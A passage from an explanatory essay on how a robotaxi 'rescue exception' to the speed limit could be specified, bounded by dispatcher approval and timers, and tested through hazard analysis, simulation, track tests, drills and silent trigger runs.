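so anything below the threshold counts as zero. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car passes pedestrians on the pavement at 15 metres per second. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody steps out. (Slowing gently raises that to 1 in 100, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross.) If the collision rule tolerates a chance of 1 in 1,000, the car drives on normally. If it tolerates none, the car has to brake hard or swerve for people who are merely walking along.

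A rescue rule could have a threshold of, say, ten preventable deaths per million trips. Under the cautious assumptions used earlier, driving at 50 instead of 65 leads to about 17 preventable deaths per million trips with typical ambulance patients, so the rule would override the speed limit. For callers with abdominal pain the figure is 0.025, so the car would stay at 50. The collision rule, which ranks highest, also needs a threshold, because driving at 65 always adds some danger and a rule that allowed none would never let the car speed.

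With both thresholds in place, the hierarchy comes close to the break-even test for speeding, so it may be simpler to apply that test directly and write the result down as a fixed speed.

Halder and colleagues also recommend that a safety operator or an automated checker approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. In the woman's case, the car should fall back to driving on at 50.

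### A second limit instead of none

Regulators of diesel engines have faced a similar problem. Many modern engines cut their own power when the exhaust-cleaning system fails or runs out of fluid, which forces the operator to fix the fault. That protects the air, but it could stall a machine in the middle of a rescue. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Emergency Vehicle Rule* (2014) lets makers of engines for off-road machines give operators short-term relief from emission controls in an emergency, such as when somebody needs the machine to protect human life. EPA's *Standards of Performance for Stationary Compression Ignition Internal Combustion Engines* (2016) allows a similar temporary override for stationary engines.

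In both cases the manufacturer designs the override in advance and a person decides to use it. Some limits also still apply, since the federal rules on eCFR require a stationary engine with this device to meet the Tier 1 standards, an older and looser set.

The EPA treats machines built for emergencies separately. Its definition of emergency equipment, also on eCFR, includes airport fire engines and bulldozers with special features for fighting wildfires. A machine that is certain to be fitted with a firefighting module counts, but one that might be doesn't. Before adding other equipment to the definition, the agency considers how far the temporary override already addresses the risk. A robotaxi is like the second kind of machine, because any robotaxi could carry a heart patient one day. That possibility is a better argument for a temporary override than for giving the whole fleet the status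 of ambulances.

Another EPA rule exempts small engines in rescue equipment. The eCFR text defines an emergency rescue as firefighting or another situation "in which a person is retrieved from imminent danger". The exemption is void unless the engine has a permanent label. Such a short definition can work for engines because misusing the exemption mainly causes more air pollution. An exception that lets a car speed needs tighter conditions because speeding can kill someone.

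Helicopter engines provide a precedent with stricter bounds. US aviation regulations define a 30-second power rating for helicopters with more than one engine. If one engine fails, the pilot may draw extra power from another for up to three 30-second periods in one flight. Mechanics must then inspect the engine and carry out prescribed maintenance. The pilot can use the extra power at once, but the inspection makes it too expensive to use casually.

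A temporary, higher limit has practical advantages over suspending the limit. A developer can test a car at 65 km/h, but not at "any speed the emergency requires". A simple safety controller can enforce two speed limits and a timer. If the emergency turns out to be false, the car has driven 15 km/h over its normal limit for a few minutes, which is bad but limited. Chest-compression devices follow the same principle by working at a fixed depth and rate.

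### A draft for the robotaxi

The following exception is an illustration. No regulator or company has proposed it, and its numbers only fit the invented trip.

| Draft clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The passenger, or someone with her, must report symptoms. A sensor alarm alone may start a call to a dispatcher but not a fast trip. | Sleeping passengers set off thousands of fast trips. |
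| An emergency dispatcher asks a fixed list of questions and confirms that minutes matter. The passenger may refuse. | The company approves fast trips to please customers, or the car speeds for a panic attack that the passenger recognises. |
| The car must expect to reach treatment at least one minute sooner than by any lawful option, including meeting an ambulance. | The car endangers people and gains nothing. |
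| On listed streets with a 50 km/h limit, the car may drive at up to 65. | The car drives at a speed, or on a street, for which nobody has tested it. |
| Every other limit stays. The car never speeds in pedestrian zones, in school zones or near people at the kerb, and it never passes a red light. | One permission switches off rules that nobody meant to change. |
| The permission covers one trip and lapses after 8 minutes or 8 kilometres. | The higher limit stays on because somebody forgot to cancel it. |
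| The car shows a flashing signal on the outside, and the dispatcher alerts the hospital. | A pedestrian misjudges the car's speed, or the patient arrives before the staff are ready. |
| The permission ends if the dispatcher or passenger withdraws it, the radio link fails or visibility drops. The car then slows to 50 and keeps going. | The car speeds unsupervised, or strands a patient at the roadside. |
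| If the passenger stops responding, the dispatcher sends the car to the nearest place where someone can treat her. | The car carries a passenger in cardiac arrest past people who could help. |
| The car stores the reported symptoms, the dispatcher's decision, the predicted arrival times, its speed and what its sensors detected. | After a crash, nobody can tell a justified trip from a mistake. |
| An independent body reviews every fast trip within 30 days. It suspends the exception if fewer than 10 of the last 200 were time-critical. | False alarms increase until fast trips kill more people than they save. |

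In temporal logic, the core of the draft is the earlier formula with more conditions:

G(*v* ≤ 50 or (*C* and *L* and *t* ≤ 8 and *d* ≤ 8 and *v* ≤ 65))

Here *C* means the dispatcher's confirmation is still valid, *L* means the car is on a listed street with nobody close to the kerb, *t* is the number of minutes since the permission began, and *d* is the number of kilometres driven since then. A simple controller could check most of this, but it would rely on the car's sensors to detect people at the kerb.

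The ban on passing red lights delays the passenger more than anything else in the draft, since ambulances seem to gain most of their time by not having to stop. A more permissive version might let the car stop at a red light and then cross if it had a clear view in every direction. But drivers on the other road have a green light, and a car without a siren gives them little warning. If the view isn't clear, the car should wait, whatever the passenger's condition.

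The caps also make the exception modest. At 65 km/h instead of the 50 km/h limit, the car gains about 17 seconds per kilometre, so it needs 3.6 kilometres of clear road to gain the required minute. Over the full 8 kilometres it gains 2.2 minutes, the most time this exception could save.

The review threshold of 10 in 200, or 1 in 20, is six times the more cautious break-even rate of 1 in 120, which leaves some room for crashes to be more common than expected. But a fleet might take months to make 200 fast trips, so the reviewers should also be able to suspend the exception after a single serious crash. The reviewers would also see medical information, so the rules would have to limit who else could see it.

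The flashing signal has no established meaning, so a pedestrian may only stare at it. A dispatcher using these questions will miss some heart attacks and approve some cases that are only indigestion. Both problems need trials, separate from the work on the wording.

### When to write no exception

Sometimes a lawful option works just as well, and the specification should then contain no exception. This draft exception would be of little use in a city where ambulances usually reach a robotaxi within four or five minutes, where most hospital trips are shorter than 3.6 kilometres, or where traffic rarely moves at 50 km/h.

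It can also be better to change the limit than to write an exception to it, for instance by adding the hospital's streets to the company's permit or letting the lifeguard open the water to the drone. This keeps the software simpler, because it needs no rule about when to ignore a boundary.

Even where speeding saves time, the benefit may be too small to justify an exception. The hypothetical fleet with half a million trips a week has about 2,600 emergencies a year. If each were time-critical and led to a six-kilometre fast trip, the exception would save about 31 lives a year at the survival rate for cardiac arrest, but only about one every three years at the low rate. At the low rate, the company would probably do more good by connecting sick passengers to a dispatcher faster, which would help all 2,600 of them without the car breaking any limit.

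## How could a rescue exception be tested?

Before a regulator let robotaxis use the draft exception, the company would have to show five things:

- The exception takes effect when it should, so a passenger whose condition is time-critical gets a fast trip.
- It stays off otherwise, including for sleeping passengers and people who are late for a flight.
- While it is on, the car keeps within the exception's own bounds, such as 65 km/h on listed streets.
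- It ends properly, so a car that loses its radio link slows to 50 and keeps going.
- It gets passengers to treatment sooner than the best lawful option would, by enough to justify the added danger.

The company would have to report all five results together, because an exception that never took effect would cause no false alarms and break no bounds but would also help nobody.

The 2026 UN regulations on automated driving systems leave open how well a system must perform in tests. Japan's representative told the vehicle standards forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing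 fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers need evidence from simulation, proving grounds and real-world trials. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. A company with a rescue exception would therefore have to set most of its own pass marks. The regulator should insist on seeing them before the tests begin, because the company may be tempted to choose marks its car has already reached.

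### Looking for hazards in the exception itself

The cheapest tests don't need a car. Engineers can go through the draft clause by clause and look for ways that the permission to speed could itself hurt someone. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, has them consider four ways in which a command can cause harm. For the robotaxi they might come up with these:

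| Fault in the permission | Example |
|---|---|
| The car gets it without needing it | A passenger invents chest pain, and the dispatcher believes him. |
| The car needs it and doesn't get it | A blackout floods the dispatchers with calls, and nobody answers. |
| It comes at the wrong time | The dispatcher approves the trip just as the passenger's heart stops, when she needs chest compressions instead. |
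| It ends too early or too late | The permission lapses after 8 kilometres, and the dispatcher simply issues another. |

The last example shows that the draft doesn't clearly forbid a second permission, so a car could speed across a whole city, 8 kilometres at a time. A car could also break the rule at the end of a listed street, where it must be back at 50. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it must start about 33 metres before that point. If a developer overlooked this, the car would still be going faster than 50 at the end of every listed street.

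*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes two relevant standards. ISO 26262 deals with failures of a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has failed. A rescue exception needs ISO 21448 at least as much, because a car that speeds for a man who only has indigestion may be working exactly as designed. ISO 26262 also rates risk partly by exposure, so if the permission is active on only one trip in 10,000, dangerous behaviour could get a mild rating just because it is rare. It would be more honest to rate the risk of each trip on which the permission is active.

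UN News reports that the UN regulations require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems covering the automated driving system's whole life. The auditors could ask to see the hazard analysis and what the company changed because of it.

### Simulated emergencies and near-misses

Simulation can produce situations that nobody would arrange on a real street. Developers could start with a trip on which the exception should apply and change one fact at a time. For example, an ambulance might become free nearby, so that speeding gains the passenger 50 seconds instead of 100, a child might be standing at the kerb, or the permission might be 8 minutes and 1 second old. In each case the exception no longer applies, so the car should drive at 50 or less, or be slowing down to it. If ten yes-or-no facts matter, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a computer can run all of them whenever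 developers change the software.

Values close to a threshold need extra tests. Suppose the predicted time saved over the ambulance hovers around the required minute. The car speeds up at 61 seconds, slows down at 59, and speeds up again at the next traffic update. The passenger gets a jerky ride, and drivers behind can't tell what the car will do next.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with what amounts to a rescue exception. Its task was to drive to a goal without falling into a hole. Every half second, its software could simulate about 30 possible moves, each up to ten seconds ahead, and estimate the danger to the robot and to a second robot that stood in for a person. In the simplest version, falling into the hole has a danger score of 10 and a low-speed collision has a score of 4, so the robot may risk a collision to prevent a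 fall. The hole existed only in software and an external tracking system supplied every robot's position, so the experiment tested the robot's choice of action but not its ability to recognize people or hazards.

With one robot to save, the rescuer left its route, intercepted the other robot and then carried on to its goal. It succeeded in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, also heading for the hole, so that two needed help at about the same time. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved both robots three times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014).

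The rescuer had time to save at least one robot in those 14 runs. But it sometimes started towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned, and was too late for both. The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. Some of the successes came from luck. The robots never started in exactly the same way, so the software sometimes detected the danger to one slightly earlier and committed the rescuer to saving that robot.

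A developer who had tested only the first situation would have reported a perfect record. With two robots in danger, the same software failed in 42% of 33 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths. A similar test for the robotaxi would be a trip on which driving to the hospital and meeting an ambulance look almost equally good. The car should probably stick to its first choice unless the other becomes better by a clear margin, which simulation can help find.

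Engineers can also check some decisions mathematically. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified a version of the robot's decision-making. They replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. The core of the robotaxi's exception is a short formula, so it should suit this method well. A proof would show that the car makes the right decision from the facts it receives, but those facts could still be wrong.

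### What a driving-rule benchmark measures

The paired images in *Better Safe Than Sorry?* test whether a model can recognise an emergency. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model would do when traffic rules conflict, which is closer to the problem of a rescue exception. It contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions on the traffic rules of five countries, illustrated with frames from a driving simulator. The questions have five levels of difficulty, from those about a single rule to those about rules that contradict each other.

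Of the 14 models tested, GPT-5 pro scored highest at the hardest level, with 44%. Guessing would score 25%, and human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of the questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do much better. One small model improved from 35% to 60% after it was trained on the benchmark's own material, prompted to work step by step, and given access to the rule books.

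Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a car was ready for a rescue exception. When rules conflict, the answer key follows a fixed order of nine priorities, with pedestrian safety first, traffic signs fifth and "emergency exceptions" last. A model that ignored a speed sign to help a dying passenger would presumably be marked wrong. Ma and colleagues needed some order to mark the answers, and they cite Chinese traffic law for theirs. But a rescue exception is meant to change that order, so a company can't use the order to test it.

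A better benchmark for rescue would contain pairs of nearly identical trips, one with a dispatcher's valid confirmation and one without. A model would get credit for a pair only if it handled both trips correctly, so a model that always sped or never sped would score zero.

Simulation can test a system in thousands of emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage with real people, but only in the kinds of emergency its designers include. If every simulated passenger reports crushing chest pain, the tests won't show how the system handles one who says she feels a bit sick. Simulation also can't show how pedestrians will react to a flashing signal they have never seen, unless somebody has already studied real pedestrians.

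The UN regulations require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft even covered the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. This level of detail may be excessive for ordinary driving, but much of the evidence for a rescue exception about crashes at 65 km/h would come from simulation, so some strictness seems justified.

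### Driving at 65 on a test track

A track test can show whether the real car brakes and detects people as well as the simulated one. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It stops in about 21 metres from 50 km/h and about 32 metres from 65 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 21 metres ahead, the car just stops in time at 50 km/h, but at 65 km/h it hits the pedestrian at about 45 km/h.

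The developer should therefore repeat the test with dummies that step out at different distances, in daylight and darkness, and on wet and dry roads. The results may show that the car can't detect a person in dark clothing early enough at 65. The developer would then have to limit fast trips to better-lit streets, reduce the higher limit or improve the sensors.

The track is also the right place to test what the car does when the permission ends. While the car is doing 65, engineers can cut the radio link, let the timer run out, or have the dispatcher withdraw approval. Each time, the car should slow smoothly to 50 and continue.

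If the track results differ from the simulator's predictions, the developers have to correct the simulator and rerun the affected tests. A few hundred track runs can't reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 trips, so a good simulator still matters after track testing.

### Drills with emergency services

The draft relies on a dispatcher to confirm the emergency and on a hospital to be ready. A drill can test both together with the car, using actors as passengers. Some would act out a heart attack, some a panic attack, and one might play a passenger who fakes illness because he is late for a train. The dispatchers wouldn't know which role each actor was playing. Observers would record how long each decision took, whether it was right, and whether the car found the emergency entrance.

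In one drill, the passenger should stop responding halfway. The dispatcher then has to abandon the fast trip and direct the car to the nearest person who can start chest compressions. This change of plan is much harder to carry out during a phone call than to write in a table. Another drill could recreate a blackout like San Francisco's, with many more callers than dispatchers. The cars should keep driving lawfully towards help while their passengers wait for an answer.

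Ambulance crews should take part in the drills too, because a crew may expect to meet the car at a corner when it has already gone on to the hospital. Drills somewhat overstate how well people perform, because people tend to pay attention when they know they are in a drill. Unannounced test calls during ordinary shifts would be more realistic, but they could delay a real caller, so a separate training line is probably the better compromise.

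### Treating needless activations as failures

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which must almost never act needlessly. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved pilots who had passed out under heavy acceleration.

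Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last, although it is the system's purpose, because fighter pilots often fly low or dive at the ground deliberately. If the system pulled up during such a manoeuvre, it could ruin the mission or endanger another aircraft. Pilots who experienced this a few times might also switch the system off and lose its protection. Test pilots therefore flew demanding low-level manoeuvres to check that it did not intervene when they were in control, as well as dives in which it had to act.

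A robotaxi company should test its exception in the same way, with at least as many harmless cases as real emergencies. The harmless cases should be hard to tell apart from real emergencies, such as panic attacks and indigestion, because an obviously harmless case, such as a comfortable passenger reading her phone, reveals very little about how well the exception works.

The aircraft has two advantages over the robotaxi. Its system can look up the position of the ground, while the robotaxi has no record it can check for chest pain. The aircraft's system can also wait until the last moment when a pull-up would still work, and an alert pilot would almost certainly have acted by then. If a robotaxi waits, its passenger loses some of the minutes that the exception is meant to save.

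### Running the trigger silently

The company can first run the exception on ordinary trips without letting it control the car. When a passenger reports symptoms, she gets all the help available within the limits. The dispatcher records whether a fast trip would have met the conditions, and the car logs when it would have sped up and how much time it would have saved. The company can later compare these records with the ambulance's actual arrival time and, if the passenger agrees, with the hospital's diagnosis.

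This is the best way to measure false triggers, meaning false alarms that would have led to a fast trip. Suppose the company wants to show that they occur on fewer than 1 trip in 100,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trips is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The 95% upper bound on *p*, the chance of a false trigger per trip, is the value that would make *n* trips without one only 5% likely. At that value, *pn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. To get the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 trips without a false trigger. If one occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the company needs about 470,000 trips in total.

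The hypothetical fleet that makes half a million trips a week would complete 300,000 in just over four days. But trips in the same few days aren't independent, because they share the same weather and software version, and a mild week in June is a poor guide to New Year's Eve. The company should spread the trips over different cities and seasons.

A software update can also make earlier results less relevant. In later experiments with a robot that helped a person choose the right button, changing one line of code made the robot competitive or aggressive. A company that updates its trigger should therefore repeat the tests unless it can show that the change doesn't affect the results.

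Missed emergencies are much harder to measure. If one trip in 10,000 involves an emergency, 300,000 trips contain only about 30. Catching all 30 would show only that the exception misses fewer than about 10%. Showing a miss rate below about 1% would take 300 emergencies without a miss, or about three million trips. The large fleet would make that many trips in six weeks, but a company with 5,000 trips a week would need more than 11 years. If one emergency in 20 were a stroke, even the large fleet would need about two years to encounter 300 strokes.

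Someone also has to find the emergencies that the trigger missed. If a passenger says nothing and collapses at home an hour later, the ride will look like any other. The company could ask hospitals whether any patients had recently arrived by robotaxi, though that would require the patients' consent or special legal permission.

Silent running also can't show how often people would make false claims, because nobody has a reason to fake chest pain until the exception goes live. It can't show how the car would behave at 65 either, because the car never goes above 50.

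### What only real fast trips can show

Crashes are so rare that testing could take decades. Under the cautious assumptions used earlier, fast trips for typical ambulance patients save about 17 lives per million trips. To show from a clean record alone that fast trips kill fewer people than they save, a company would need to complete about 176,000 of them without causing a death. The large fleet, with 2,600 emergencies a year, would need about 68 years to do that. Concas and colleagues report a similar problem for ordinary automated driving. Confirming one proposed target, a single catastrophic failure per billion hours, would take several billion hours of testing.

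The company can't show the benefit by counting lives either, since it expects to save only about one every three years at the low survival rate. It could instead measure the minutes gained on every trip and combine them with medical evidence about how much each minute improves survival. To assess crash risk, it could count hard braking and close passes, which happen far more often than deaths. These events are weaker evidence than deaths, because hard braking is sometimes the right response.

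The UN regulations require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment and to fit equipment that stores safety-relevant data. Rescue trips would need their own category in those reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the draft counted some incidents by whether someone needed medical attention and relied on detecting an ambulance. Nearly every rescue trip would involve one or both, so the reports should separate passengers who were already ill from people the car injured.

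The company would be wise to start with a few streets in one city and have someone review every trip. The draft exception already includes a test, a stopping rule that suspends fast trips if fewer than 10 of the last 200 were time-critical, but it can give the wrong result. If 1 fast trip in 8 is truly time-critical, a given batch of 200 has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a suspension. If the true share is 1 in 20, a suspension is about as likely as not. At 1 in 50, the rule suspends the exception about 99% of the time. Because 1 in 50 is still above the cautious break-even rate of 1 in 120, the reviewers would very probably stop the fast trips before false alarms alone made them do more harm than good.
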